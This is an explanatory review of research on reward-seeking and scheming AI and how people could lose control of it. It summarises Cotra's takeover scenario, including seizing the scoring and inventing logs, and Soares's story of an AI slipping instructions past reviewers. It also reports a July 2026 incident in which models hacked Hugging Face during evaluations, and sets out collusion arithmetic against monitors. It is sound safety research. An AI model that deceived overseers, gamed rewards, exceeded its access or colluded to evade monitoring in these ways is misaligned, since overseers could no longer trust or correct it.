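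To avoid the problem, Højmark and colleagues changed what models believed by training them further on invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. One copy of a model learned that an automatic grader rewarded finishing the task at all costs, while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. Another copy learned the reverse. Each copy then did a coding task in which it had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, but could not finish the work without breaking that promise. The models were snapshots of OpenAI's o3 from a training run without safety training. The late snapshot broke its promise 87% of the time when it had learned that the grader rewarded finishing, and 9% of the time when it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty. An early snapshot did so 40% and 24% of the time. The late snapshot also showed the larger gap in a second task, where it faced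 bad consequences unless it falsified regulatory reports.

These results support Carlsmith's expectation that a model can be very responsive to what it thinks earns reward. They don't show that an honest test would work, because the beliefs were false, which made the experiment closer to a trap. Whether developers could persuade a model to believe a true offer remains open. The method also can't distinguish an AI that values reward for its own sake from one that seeks it as a means to something else, so a schemer might produce the same results. Højmark and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that the evidence for a rise during training comes from a single run, that most of their tasks were short, and that they had to adjust the method extensively before it gave reliable results. If it found nothing in a new model, the setup might be the cause.

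An AI may believe an offer and still not want what the tester is offering. Carlsmith considers an AI that cares about whether training reinforces its behaviour. Suppose developers promise it a score of 100 for lying, record the 100, and then train it not to lie. The AI would get the promised score but not the reinforcement it wants, so it has no reason to reveal anything. To give it a reason, the developers would have to reinforce the lie, perhaps in a copy that they never release. A deployment influence-seeker would be harder to tempt, because confessing could prevent the deployment it wants.

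A model's confession to reward-seeking is ambiguous because, as Carlsmith notes, a sufficiently shrewd schemer could guess what the testers were looking for and pretend to be a reward-seeker. It would have most reason to do so if developers considered reward-seekers manageable and kept using them, and Carlsmith's proposal to create reward-seekers deliberately would give schemers that incentive.

An AI that doesn't confess may be trustworthy, but it may also be a schemer holding out for more, a reward-seeker that doubts the offer, or an AI that wants deployment. Mallen points out that withdrawing every model that confesses will favour the ones that don't. Suppose developers test 100 models, of which 60 are reward-seekers, 20 are schemers and 20 have the goals their developers intended. If the test exposes 90% of the reward-seekers and 10% of the schemers, and the developers discard those,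 44 models remain: 6 reward-seekers, 18 schemers and 20 with the intended goals. The share with the intended goals has risen from 20% to about 45%, which is an improvement. But schemers now make up about 41% of the models, up from 20%, and three-quarters of those with bad goals, up from a quarter.

The proportions are invented, but schemers will make up a larger share of the models with bad goals whenever a test catches reward-seekers more easily, as Carlsmith expects. Mallen thinks the effect could be substantial if developers run honest tests throughout training and keep adjusting the incentives in response, because they would repeatedly select for models that don't reveal themselves.

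## Why catastrophe may not need a long-term plan

Carlsmith's comparison concerns AIs that developers can still confine, test and put to useful work. Other researchers argue that the advantages he describes disappear as AIs become more capable, and that people could then lose control even if no AI had planned this across many tasks. Ajeya Cotra, who was then at Open Philanthropy, expects a sufficiently capable AI to take control because that is the surest way to get a good score. Paul Christiano worries that people could gradually lose control through AI work that only looks good. Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues that developers cannot remove deception as if it were a separate trait.

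### Taking control to protect a score

In *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI*, Cotra (2022) imagines a company, Magma, that trains a single model to do scientific research. People rate the model's work on a huge variety of tasks, and training reinforces whatever they rate highly. Cotra assumes that Magma keeps building the most powerful model it can, that this training method keeps working as models grow, and that the company takes only obvious precautions against an AI takeover. Under these assumptions, she thinks a takeover is more likely than not. She describes what would happen without extra precautions to show what those precautions have to achieve, and doesn't claim that companies will really be so careless.

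In the laboratory, the model gets its best ratings by doing good work most of the time and misleading people when they are wrong or easily impressed. If the Catholic Church had trained it in the 1400s, it would have scored better by concealing that the Earth goes round the Sun. Cotra thinks this alone does limited harm, since students, advertisers and politicians often do similar things. The danger comes when Magma puts hundreds of thousands or millions of copies to work on research outside the laboratory. They soon work too fast for anyone to follow, and Magma's staff can judge only broad results, such as whether profits are rising. Cotra compares the staff to someone from 1700 trying to follow a sped-up film of everything that happened up to 2022.

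At that point, the copies might get a better score by seizing control of the scoring than by pleasing the people who score them. In his May 2026 essay for Redwood Research, Mallen calls this outcome enforcement, in which an AI disempowers people so that they can't deny it the result it wants. That result can be modest. Magma could in principle give the model full marks for everything, but then training on the scores would no longer improve its work. People also make mistakes when they score, so a model under human control can expect somewhat less than the maximum.

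A simple inequality expresses the choice. Let the maximum score be 1, let c be the score the model expects if it cooperates, and let f be the score it expects if it tries to take over and fails. If p is the chance that a takeover succeeds, trying has the higher expected score when

p + (1 − p)f > c, which is the same as p > (c − f)/(1 − f).

Suppose a successful takeover scores 1, cooperation scores 0.9 and a failed attempt scores 0. Attempting a takeover then has a higher expected score than cooperating once its chance of success exceeds 90%. If Magma punishes failure with a score of −1, the chance has to exceed 95%. These figures are invented, but as long as cooperation scores less than a successful takeover, some chance of success is high enough to favor an attempt. Cotra expects a model that keeps improving to reach that chance eventually.

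Her story requires a series of abilities:

1. **Knowing its situation.** The model must understand that people are training it and what they reward. Cotra expects this to come with the job, because a model that can do AI research will know how people train models like itself.
2. **Planning in unfamiliar conditions.** It must see that something it never did in training would raise its score.
3. **Outrunning its supervisors.** It must work so fast, and in so many copies, that people cannot check individual decisions. Developers partly control this, since they decide how many copies to run and what to connect them to.
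4. **Seizing whatever determines the score.** If the model values the number in Magma's records, it must capture the data centre and edit the number. If it values what certain people enter, it must be able to coerce them. If it values their belief that it is doing well, it must control everything they see, perhaps by inventing logs and bug reports.
5. **Holding on.** It must then stop people from retaking control and recording a terrible score.

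Cotra stresses that the model is still doing what training taught it to do and has never malfunctioned, even though the best method is now different. Larger models usually cope better with new conditions, which fixes many everyday faults, but she expects that same ability to make this problem worse.

A critic of Carlsmith's report gave the example of an AI that could force its raters into suits that only allow them to give a thumbs up. During a training simulation it declines, because the real raters outside the simulation would mark it down. Once the real raters are within reach, it forces them into the suits. Both times it wanted a good rating on the current episode and never had to plan for a later one. To an observer, the abrupt change would look very like a treacherous turn.

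If Magma catches an early attempt and trains the model against it, Cotra expects the model to avoid only what people could discover and punish later, much as Carlsmith feared would happen after an honest test. A quick takeover that left nobody able to punish the model would still earn the highest score. The model could be patient without a long-term plan, because it could consider each episode separately and hold back whenever it expected people to stop it.

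### How much the Hugging Face incident shows

Mallen used to think that even if a takeover were the best way for an AI to reach its goal, the AI might fall back on habits from training and never attempt anything so different. Then, in July 2026, OpenAI models undergoing cybersecurity evaluations got onto the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models (OpenAI, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead*, 2026).

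In a July 2026 post for Redwood Research, Mallen and his co-authors argued that the models' behaviour roughly fitted score-seeking. They guessed that OpenAI's training had never rewarded hacking an outside company to cheat on a test. If so, the models had extended score-seeking to a new kind of action, against their developers' wishes, and had broken through real defences without hesitating. Mallen and his co-authors thought more capable models might treat society's defences against a takeover the same way.

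This extrapolates a long way from one incident. A reader of the post objected that score-seeking was an inference about the models' motives, and that the public evidence didn't show a lasting drive for power. The models were also running with reduced safeguards. Mallen and his co-authors acknowledged that they had limited information, and that hacking in a hacking evaluation may not be so far from what a model has learned. The incident makes it harder to argue that models will stick to familiar ways of cheating, but it provides little evidence about whether they could seize control of their scoring and keep it.

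### Short episodes and modest aims

Carlsmith's point about short episodes still applies. An assistant with an hour to write a login system can't take over a data centre, and another instance with its own score has no obvious reason to continue the attempt.

Cotra's scenario partly avoids this objection. Her AI copies act together, and in one outcome she describes, they keep their rewards high indefinitely, which means they care about more than the current episode. Her argument is therefore stronger against the idea that an AI that only wants reward must be harmless than against Carlsmith, whose reward-seeker stops caring about reward when the episode ends. Applying her argument to strictly short-sighted AIs requires explaining why separate instances would cooperate. Mallen thinks sufficiently capable ones would find a way, but he doesn't treat this as certain.

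Developers can make short episodes a better safeguard by assigning smaller tasks. Mallen contrasts telling an AI to advance the frontier of AI capabilities with giving many separate instances narrow jobs, such as making one part of training more efficient on a small budget. An instance with a narrow job has less to gain from an ambitious plan. But dividing the work this way leads to poorer cooperation, as in a large bureaucracy, and companies may not accept that until they have seen some alarming behaviour.

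Mallen's proposal to give such AIs most of what they want would raise c in the inequality above. If cooperation brings 0.99 and a failed takeover −1, an attempt is worthwhile only when its chance of success exceeds 99.5%. That could keep a model cooperative for much longer. But if a company trains the model on its everyday work, it needs scores that distinguish good work from bad, so it can't give everything 0.99. The model also has to believe that people will keep their promise after they have built much stronger AIs. Mallen suspects that an AI that cares about its fitness over a long period would doubt this and might prefer to guarantee the outcome itself.

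Mallen has some sympathy with the doubt that an AI would conquer the world for a good score, since the aim is so unambitious. He also doubts that AIs capable of a takeover would still be fitness-seekers, partly because their motives might have drifted toward something more ambitious. But he claims that if they are still fitness-seekers when a takeover becomes easy, there is a high risk that they will attempt one.

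In the July 2026 post, he and his co-authors said they were still somewhat less worried about a takeover by this kind of AI than by schemers. Their reasons included those Mallen had given in May, which were less sabotage, less collusion and misbehaviour that is easier to notice. They also thought such an AI would need to be somewhat more capable than a schemer to pose the same direct threat. But they noted that if AI abilities are improving very quickly, this might delay the threat by only a few weeks or months.

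### Work that only looks good

People might lose control without any AI seizing it. Paul Christiano (2019), in *What failure looks like*, begins with the worry that Alexander credited to him, that AI will be much better at serving goals people can measure than goals they can't. Someone who wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many kinds of persuasion and keep whatever works. Helping Bob decide whether to vote for Alice is much harder to learn by trial and error, because nobody can quickly check whether the help was good. Christiano expects machine learning to widen the gap by searching through enormous numbers of ways to achieve whatever people can measure.

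He imagines police forces using AI to reduce complaints and make people feel safer. This works at first, but eventually the easiest way to improve the figures is to hide failures, suppress complaints and manipulate the public. Advisers likewise convince investors that their money is changing the world when it isn't. For a while people notice such problems and choose better measures. As society becomes more complicated, they hand that job to AI systems too, and those systems also pursue something measurable. People may never all agree that things have gone wrong, because for a time they really are getting richer.

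Each deception in this story serves a local objective, which is fewer complaints for the police system and a satisfied client for the adviser. No system intends the outcome. In the talk *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, Christiano said it was possible that an AI would scheme to outmanoeuvre people, but he thought the most likely dangers involved a world in which very few people understand the most important areas of activity.

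Christiano also described a more sudden failure, in which some systems, closer to schemers, seek influence and behave well until people can no longer recover. He thought these systems could turn the slow decline into a rapid and much worse one, so the two failures may well occur together.

Mallen applies the concern about measurement to AI research and calls the result "Potemkin work", meaning work that looks impressive but has no substance. Researchers can usually test whether a change makes a model more capable, but they have no such quick check for safety research. AIs that do well only where somebody might check will therefore help more with building powerful systems than with making them safe.

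Suppose a company decides whether to release a new model based on ten safety investigations, each by a different AI instance. Each investigation has a 20% chance of finding a serious problem, and an instance that finds one leaves it out of its report half the time because a reassuring report scores better. Each report then has a 10% chance of hiding a problem, and the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. These numbers are invented, but no instance needs to know about the other reports or care whether the company releases the model. Honest mistakes would sometimes make the model look worse than it is, whereas these omissions all make it look better.

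The July 2026 post adds that discovering the problem may not be enough. If AIs are already speeding up AI development, people may know that the safety work is unreliable and still have nothing better to rely on, because they can't do the work fast enough themselves.

Not all poor work of this sort would be deceptive. Mallen points out that AIs might do badly on hard-to-check tasks because they got little useful feedback on them in training, or because they don't try very hard. A company that relied on the results would be in much the same trouble. But the remedy would differ, because an AI that is hiding what it knows could do better if the incentives changed.

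A short-sighted AI has an advantage here, since Mallen expects better scoring to improve its work after only a little further training. He also suggests a way to score work whose real value won't be clear for years. Each month, an AI could predict the next month's forecast of the final outcome, until the outcome is known. Each forecast then gets a score within a month. The scheme depends on measuring the final outcome honestly, and he warns that an AI learning to game a long-term measure could be more catastrophic.

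He also suggests that sloppy work could help. If AIs that can't do good safety research also slow AI development, people get more time to do the research themselves. This would help only if people used the time well and the delay did more good than the large amount of misleading work did harm to public understanding.

*Critiquing "What failure looks like"* raises three objections to Christiano's scenario, without claiming that any is decisive. According to its summary, the scenario requires easy goals to have a much bigger advantage over hard ones in machine learning than they do among people and their institutions. Governments and companies have always chased misleading figures, and societies have often corrected them. Christiano himself says that the early stages would look a lot like ordinary corporate lobbying.

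Other critics argue that people could change course once they noticed the decline, unless AI systems resisted attempts to take back control, which would be a form of power-seeking. On the podcast AXRP (2021), Christiano said that people would eventually be unable to reverse the changes, because the collective system they had built would be much more powerful than they were and almost everyone active in the world, AIs included, would oppose them. The resistance needn't come from a long-term plan, since an AI police system might fight a reform just to protect this year's figures. But the systems would have to be strong enough to win, so the catastrophic version of Christiano's story requires AI to have much the same power over people as Cotra's does.

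### Deception as ordinary problem-solving

Developers might hope to avoid these outcomes by training AIs not to deceive. In an argument he called deep deceptiveness, Soares (2023) said this is harder than it sounds. Whether misleading its operators would help an AI reach its objective depends on the AI's circumstances, and a general problem-solver is good at discovering useful facts like this and acting on them, even without anything like a deceptive character.

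He illustrates this with a story that he admits is fanciful. An AI designs biology experiments and sends instructions to a laboratory. Its training has left it with a mechanism that shuts down any thought leading toward deception. The AI notices that long sets of instructions cause long delays, and it calculates a small chance that a very long set will lock up the laboratory for 200 years. In fact, the delays happen because people are reviewing the instructions. Whenever the AI starts to reason about the reviewers, the mechanism stops the thought.

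When the AI's reasoning stalls, one part of it restates the problem as an abstract diagram of points and links and searches for a route through it, a technique that has worked on strategy games and computer networks. Nothing in the diagram resembles deception, so the mechanism that reacts to deception isn't triggered. The search finds that the AI should wait for a particular weekday and send about a dozen small requests before the long one. This gets the instructions past the reviewers, although the AI only wanted to finish its experiments.

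Developers could train the AI not to think about fooling reviewers without making it much worse at biology, but they couldn't train it to stop looking at problems from new angles, because research constantly requires that. Soares concludes that good behaviour in a young AI is weak evidence of how it will behave once it can combine its skills in more ways.

He sees two solutions. Developers could make sure that deception really doesn't help the AI, or that the AI never combines its skills in a way that lets it discover the benefit. He thinks people who propose simply penalising deception are relying on the second solution, which requires a much better understanding of the AI's thinking than they expect.

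A researcher who read a draft replied that people who want honest AI mostly hope to train models to report their own reasoning faithfully, rather than just punishing deceptive behaviour. Soares thought this ran into a similar difficulty, because an AI could understand its reasoning and still not care about reporting it. The same researcher asked why a blocked AI would use something as elaborate as an abstract diagram when there might be a more ordinary way around the block. Soares thought this was a fair question, though a more ordinary route would, if anything, be easier for the AI to find.

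The story explains how deception could return after training, but its harm is small, since the reviewers just miss a chance to read a long document. It could be catastrophic only if the AI had much more power or a much more dangerous task. Soares's first solution also seems more practical for an AI that cares only about the current episode, because a reliable check, such as rerunning the login tests, removes its reason to lie. But no test can be rerun to check a judgement about whether a future model will be safe, and on work like that even a short-sighted AI may do best by misleading people.

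## Whether the end of an episode really limits what an AI aims at

A reliable check removes an AI's reason to lie, but only if the AI is short-sighted. The reassuring arguments assume that an AI's aims stop at the end of its episode. But developers choose where one episode ends and the next begins, and the aims an AI picks up in training may extend beyond that boundary.

### Two meanings of "episode"

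Carlsmith distinguishes the intuitive episode from the incentivised episode. The intuitive episode is the stretch of work that developers find it natural to score as a unit, such as a game of chess or a conversation with a user. The incentivised episode is the time after an action over which training actively penalises a model for ignoring the consequences. If a training run lasts from 1 January to 1 July, its incentivised episode may be much shorter than six months but can't be longer, because the algorithm makes no adjustments after 1 July.

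A simple game shows how the two can differ. Every day an agent either takes 1 point for itself or gives 10 points to the next day's agent, and the developers call each day an episode. Taking the point always leaves the agent 1 point better off that day, so an agent that cared only about that day would take it every time. Carlsmith describes experiments by Krueger and colleagues in 2020, in which simple agents trained with policy gradients, a standard method, learned to do this. But some agents trained with another method, Q-learning, learned to give points to the next day's agent almost 90% of the time, even though the algorithm ignored rewards from later days.

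Carlsmith's tentative explanation is that Q-learning averages the rewards that have accompanied each choice. During a long run of giving, each time the agent gives, it also receives 10 points from its gift the day before, so giving gets a high average. During a long run of taking, it gets only the 1 point it takes each day. The algorithm therefore credits today's choice with points that yesterday's choice produced. Although the intuitive episode was a day, training favoured behaviour that earned more points across days.

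A developer could make the same mistake with a language model by treating each small piece of text it produces as a separate episode and inferring that it never learns to look further ahead. In fact, training also pushes the model to do work early in a text that helps it predict later pieces. Carlsmith concludes that developers have to examine the details of a training process, and preferably run experiments, before assuming that it doesn't reward planning across episodes.

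Even if developers identify the incentivised episode correctly, the episode limits only what training rewards. A model that learns to collect gold coins for ten minutes might end up wanting coins for ten minutes or forever, and both goals can earn the same score. Training penalises a model that gives up coins now to get more next year, but a model with the longer goal can avoid the penalty by collecting coins now and waiting. Carlsmith compares this with evolution, which has run for only a few billion years but has produced some people who care about what happens in a trillion years.

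One reader of Carlsmith's report objected that the incentivised episode is a confused concept, and that some of his conclusions about longer-term goals don't follow from it. The reader allowed that the objection might make little practical difference if it only meant that something he had ruled out by definition was instead rare. Carlsmith admits that the definition gets tricky. For example, a supervisor who could perfectly predict next year's results and score the model on them today would adjust the model exactly as if training had waited a year for those results.

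### How an aim can outlast its episode

Carlsmith warned that longer episodes leave room for longer plans. Redwood Research describes how episodes could become longer without anybody deciding on it. If a company keeps training a model on its real work and scores each action by its estimated contribution to the success of the whole deployment, the model may treat the entire deployment as one episode.

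Longer episodes may also make a model more likely to care about what happens after they end. Carlsmith points out that a month is still very different from a trillion years, and that training on month-long episodes gives a model no direct reason to care about the distant future. But he suspects that a model used to thinking about next month already has many of the habits and beliefs needed for longer-term planning, though he calls part of this intuition hazy.

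Developers will sometimes want goals that outlast the episode. A company that wants an AI to maximise its profit over the next year can't wait a year to score each decision, so it might reward the AI today for decisions that look likely to be profitable. If this works as intended, the AI comes to care about profits that were never measured in training. Carlsmith worries that such judgements are too imprecise to control which long-term goal the AI acquires. The company might be able to tell that a decision will probably make money but not that it will also harm other people.

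An AI can still care about a score after it finishes the work being scored. Suppose the login assistant finishes at 5 pm and the grader enters 0.9 in a database. If the assistant wanted the grader to enter a high number, it has succeeded. If it wanted the database to show a high number, it could still fail, because an engineer may correct the entry next week or delete the database next year. The two versions behave identically until 5 pm, so training can't distinguish them unless somebody edits scores during training. The second version would benefit from lasting control over the database, because the entry never becomes safe from changes. This is the AI Carlsmith warned about, which wants nobody ever to edit its recorded reward. But the assistant normally stops running when the episode ends, so it would have to act before then or get another instance to guard the entry.

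A reward can also come after an episode ends. If a company keeps the transcript, somebody could train the model on it years later, and the model might take this into account. Mallen suggests that software using one AI to monitor another might delete the monitor's transcripts, so that nobody can reward the monitor's decisions later.

An AI may also have a broad idea of whose reward it is seeking. In a 2026 post, Anders Woodruff, with extensive help from Mallen, contrasts on-episode reward-seekers, the kind Carlsmith described, with beyond-episode reward-seekers, which want reward for something larger, such as every instance of the same model. Models learn from text that usually refers to an AI by a single name, as if all its instances were one individual. Developers may strengthen this impression by training the model to have a consistent character. If they do so before most of the reinforcement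 learning, the model may already think of itself as all its copies by the time it learns to seek reward.

There is a little evidence that an AI's aims can extend beyond the current episode. Researchers made a model prone to reward hacking, which means getting a high score in ways its developers didn't intend. When asked to write instructions for a reward-hacking detector, it reasoned about how to weaken them subtly, although nobody was going to use the detector on that episode. Meinke, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, thinks similar sabotage is mild evidence that a model wanted future instances of itself to have an easier time. Woodruff cautions that researchers built the model to hack rewards.

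### Estimates for reward-seekers

Woodruff expects training to discourage beyond-episode reward-seeking when episodes affect each other. Suppose developers follow each coding task with a separately scored episode in which the model must confess any cheating. An on-episode reward-seeker confesses because that earns the reward. A beyond-episode reward-seeker may keep quiet to stop the developers from closing the loophole, which lowers its confession score. Similarly, a model that neglects its own part of a shared program to help another instance loses reward if developers score each part separately.

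Training can respond to these losses by changing what the model wants. But the model may instead learn to confess while still caring about all its copies, because it realises that a low score would lead training to change its goals. Researchers call this goal-guarding. If episodes never affect each other, training may produce neither result, and a beyond-episode reward-seeker could survive without hiding anything. Woodruff thinks current training mostly lacks interactions between episodes, but expects them to become more common as developers train models to work together.

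Woodruff thinks a change from beyond-episode to on-episode reward-seeking could be small, since both involve wanting reward and differ mainly in whose reward counts. A model that wants paperclips would need a larger change. Helping another copy is also easy during training, so a beyond-episode reward-seeker will often be tempted into a choice that lowers its own reward, whereas an AI that wants to fill the world with paperclips knows it can't do so yet. Both points make it more likely that training produces an on-episode reward-seeker. But because the two kinds of reward-seeking are so similar, a model could easily drift the other way after release. A goal-guarding model is also more likely to pass developers' tests, and it already understands how people score its work.

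For models that companies deploy in the near future, he tentatively gives these probabilities:

| What the reward-seeker wants | Does it protect its goal during training? | Probability |
|---|---|---:|
| Reward on the current episode | Not applicable | 55% |
| Reward beyond the episode | Yes | 25% |
| Reward beyond the episode | No | 20% |

He leans toward on-episode reward-seekers because he doubts near-future models will be good at goal-guarding, thinks their sense of self is easy to change, and expects training episodes to interact somewhat. He also notes that Claude Opus 4.6 occasionally expresses concern about a conversation ending, which suggests it partly identifies with the single instance.

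The percentages are one informed person's judgement, and they apply only to AIs that want reward for its own sake. They don't cover schemers that want something else, or how likely a model is to be a reward-seeker, so they can't settle which kind of deception carries more total risk. Even for reward-seekers, he gives a 45% chance that the AI's aim extends past the episode.

Existing experiments don't settle the matter either. *11 open empirical problems in reward seeking*, a list from Apollo Research, suggests that current models probably try to please graders without an ulterior motive. The belief-changing experiments by Højmark and colleagues can't rule out such a motive, so the list proposes changing what a model believes about the consequences of pleasing a grader. If a model tries harder to please graders when it believes they control its chances of reaching a long-term goal, pleasing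 them is probably a means to that goal.

### Aims narrower and wider than an episode

An AI's aims can also be narrower than the episode. In *Fitness-Seekers*, Mallen describes an AI that cares only about how strongly training reinforces its current action. In basic reinforcement learning, this depends on the return, the sum of rewards that come after the action:

Gₜ = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …

Here r is the reward at each step, and γ, between 0 and 1, determines how much later rewards count. If developers give one reward at the end and γ is 1, every action in an episode has the same return, and an AI that cares only about the current action behaves like one that cares about the whole episode. The two can behave differently when rewards arrive before the end.

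For example, suppose the login assistant has earned 0.4 for its design and expects 1 for its code. If it points out a flaw in the design, it will earn 1.1 for the code, but the grader will cut the design score by 0.3. An AI that wants a high total keeps quiet, because revealing the flaw would lower its total from 1.4 to 1.2. An AI that cares only about the present action reveals the flaw, because that action then scores higher. In this case a narrower aim makes the AI more honest. Redwood Research thinks such AIs may be safer, since taking over in one action would be nearly impossible, but Mallen is only somewhat reassured because the AI might still find ways to cooperate across separate actions.

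At the other extreme is the deployment influence-seeker, which wants to remain in use. How far ahead it looks depends on how developers choose which model to keep. If they choose every month, it may look a month ahead. If it cared about influence decades from now, it would be more like a schemer. Mallen thinks withdrawing every model that confesses to reward-seeking could favour influence-seekers as well as schemers. An influence-seeker's time limit may also not hold after release, because once it has little more influence to gain soon, a slight interest in the more distant future could affect its choices more.

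Even a slight mixture of motives can matter. An assistant might mainly want a high score but slightly prefer that AIs have more power next year. It would still take the reward in an honest test, because the reward matters much more to it. But if it could leave a security fault that no test covers, it would lose no reward by doing so, and its slight preference might be enough to make it leave the fault. An honest test could therefore correctly reveal the AI's main motive but not the risk of early undermining.

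### Drift after release

A model's aims may change in the months after release. Mallen expects reward-seekers to be especially prone to this because their goal may stop making sense outside training, where there isn't always a score to pursue. A model that sees strong evidence that nobody is scoring it might act as though it were still in training, fall back on other motives or start to think about what it really wants. Mallen considers the last possibility hard to predict. A large or impossible assignment might also push a model toward more ambitious behaviour, and so might a lie that leads to further lies to protect it.

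Instances can pass such changes on through memory files, workplace messages, shared code or further training. Mallen thinks long-term goals have an advantage in spreading this way, because an AI that wants something next year has a reason to recruit later instances, whereas an AI that wants only today's score usually doesn't. The change may need to happen only once. At an invented rate of one in a million per run, the chance that a lasting ambition would develop at least once in a million independent runs is 1 − (1 − 10⁻⁶)^1,000,000, or about 63%. The ambition would still have to spread and escape notice.

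Mallen's real-world example is Grok, xAI's chatbot, which for a while often called itself "MechaHitler" on the social network X. This shows that an odd trait can spread during use, but a nickname is very different from a plan. Mallen considers drift the most plausible way for AI used inside a company to directly cause a catastrophic loss of control, though he thinks all such routes are implausible for now.

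Developers can restrict the messages that instances leave for one another, run monitors without lasting memory, and test models throughout their use instead of only before release. Mallen also proposes a test in which people playing a misaligned AI control only a small share of its actions and try to cause a failure elsewhere. Training a model on its real work would leave less room for drift, since its behaviour would have to keep earning reward, but it could also produce the deployment-long episode described earlier.

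### Building the limit into training

Some researchers have tried to design training so that it doesn't reward long plans that people can't understand. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose a method they call myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval. Ordinary reinforcement learning adjusts each action according to all the rewards that follow. MONA adjusts it only according to

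reward for this step + approval for this step.

The approval is an overseer's estimate of how useful the step will be later, so the AI can learn to do things that pay off in the long run if the overseer can see why they would. It gains nothing from arranging a later reward that the overseer didn't foresee, because that reward never affects the earlier step.

Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this in three situations they designed to tempt an AI into cheating over several steps. In one, a language model wrote tests for a program and then the program itself. The grader checked that the tests were correct but not that they covered the whole problem. With ordinary training, the model learned to write very simple tests that its code could easily pass. With MONA, it scored lower on the training measure but did better on high-quality tests that the researchers had held back.

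The loan experiment comes closer to deception. A model had to rewrite a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then approve or reject it using only the rewritten version. The researchers arranged the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer, while cash flow did so only 70% of the time. After ordinary training, the model still used nationality without mentioning it. It described a Welsh applicant's finances more favourably than those of an otherwise identical English one, and that difference in tone affected its later decision. The model trained with MONA did about as well as it could without nationality, and changing the nationality didn't affect its decisions.

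In a follow-up, *MONA three month later*, the team reported that in one version of this experiment they had accidentally rewarded mentions of nationality instead of penalising them. The ordinarily trained model hid it anyway. They suspect that earlier safety training had made it reluctant to mention nationality openly, so a hidden signal was easier to learn. If so, an AI can learn to conceal its reasons even when nobody penalises it for stating them.

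The third test used a simple grid on which an agent earned 1 point for pushing a box into a hole and lost 0.01 for every step. A camera ended the game when it detected a box going in, but the agent could block the camera with one box and then push both in. If the honest route takes 5 steps and the other takes 15, they earn 0.95 and 1.85, so an agent that adds up the whole game's rewards blocks the camera. The MONA agent didn't, because blocking the camera earned no immediate reward and no approval. As the researchers let the agent count rewards further ahead, blocking became more likely. The follow-up also reports that MONA could train an agent that already blocked the camera to stop.

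Farquhar and colleagues say that MONA's better behaviour comes with less measured reward, almost by definition, and that MONA would struggle to discover something like AlphaGo's move 37, which baffled expert Go players before they recognised it as brilliant. They don't recommend MONA for current systems because they thought developers could probably still detect and correct those systems' cheating. They intend it for much more capable AI working on tasks where people can't reliably judge the results.

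Approval also has to reflect whether the overseer understands why a step is good, which is much harder to automate than checking results. When the researchers instead based approval on what a fixed copy of the model did with the rewritten loan application, the hidden use of nationality returned. The copy responded to the application's tone, so approval rewarded the tone that produced the best result. An overseer who relied on a very accurate forecast of the outcome could cause the same problem.

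In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, Heath (2026) replaced the ideal overseer in the grid game with one learned from examples. In data released with the original work, the agent cheated 91.5% of the time after ordinary training. With MONA and ideal approval, it cheated 0% of the time and did what the designers intended 99.9% of the time. Heath's best learned overseer also led to no observed cheating, but the agent did what the designers intended only 11.9% of the time. It was trained for at most 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original, so it may not have learned the game. The absence of cheating is therefore weak evidence that the overseer would prevent a competent agent from cheating.

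MONA does not address deception within a single step. A chatbot can still flatter its user, and a programming assistant can still write code that recognises the expected tests and prints the right answers. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that the AI still has an incentive to manipulate the overseer who approves its current step. They hope people will find such tricks easier to catch, and advise developers to keep each step too small for the AI to do unacceptable damage in it. For a very capable AI, that might require very small steps.

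MONA also doesn't guarantee that an AI's aims are short-sighted. It removes one incentive for long plans, but the AI might acquire longer-term goals in some other way, such as from its character training. The follow-up says that MONA doesn't directly address goals that training produces by accident. A far-sighted overseer's approval might also teach the AI to care about the future the overseer has in mind, as Carlsmith's example of the company that rewards decisions likely to make money next year suggests. Mallen thinks MONA favours AIs that care about single actions over those that care about whole episodes, but could also produce a mixture of other motives.

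Redwood Research's *Fail safe(r) at alignment by channeling reward-hacking into a "spillway" motivation* proposes deliberately giving a model a drive to score well on its current task, by whatever criteria the user describes, in the hope that pressure to cheat would strengthen this drive instead of a more dangerous one. Developers could then easily satisfy the drive by assigning a high score. But Mallen warns that the proposal might make reward hacking more common, and it would fail if the model's drive turned into a longer-term ambition once it began to reflect on what it wanted.

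## Whether separate episodes can act together

Even if each AI's aims stop at the end of its episode, many such AIs could do something larger by helping one another. Whether they would depends on what they stand to gain from each other. The reassuring view is that they wouldn't, because each instance pursues its own score, so their lies are unrelated and never amount to a plan.

### When an instance would inform, and when it would help

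Take a monitor whose job is to catch another instance cheating. Suppose it scores 1 for a report that the developers confirm, 0 for saying nothing and −1 for a false alarm. If q is the chance that the developers will confirm the report, reporting has an expected score of

q − (1 − q) = 2q − 1,

which is above zero whenever q is more than one half. A monitor that wants only its own score will therefore turn in the cheat if the evidence is reasonably good. The cheat can't usually buy its silence, and the fact that they are copies of the same model means nothing to an AI that doesn't care about its copies. Mallen has this kind of case in mind when he expects reward-seeking instances to inform on one another.

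The same monitor might behave differently if it had its own task to pass. Suppose two agents have tasks that nobody can do honestly, and each knows half of what is needed to fool the scorer. If they pool what they know, each has an 80% chance of a passing score, worth 1. A supervisor offers 0.3 to any agent that reports the other, and an agent that pools and is reported gets nothing. If t is the chance that the other agent will pool, pooling is worth 0.8t and reporting is worth 0.3, so pooling is better when t is above 0.375. Neither agent needs to care about the other or about anything that happens after the task. Both will report if the supervisor raises the offer to 0.9, since that is more than pooling can be worth, but they have little reason not to pool if the supervisor offers nothing.

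In this example each agent needs the other at the same moment. Sharing is harder to explain when an agent already has what it wants. Suppose ten agents search separately for a way to fool the scorer, and each has a 5% chance of finding one. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%, so every agent would like to belong to a group that shares its findings. But an agent that has found a way gains nothing by telling the other nine. A selfish agent would read what the others posted and post nothing itself. Two agents could get round this by trading favours, but only while both are still running.

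Copies of one model might also reason that they will all make the same choice. An agent that believes this may prefer to share, because it does better if all ten share than if none do. Philosophers disagree about whether this is a good reason to act, since one agent's choice doesn't cause the others'. Woodruff's beyond-episode reward-seekers wouldn't need this argument to share, because they want reward for all their copies.

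### Whether failures are consistent enough to add up

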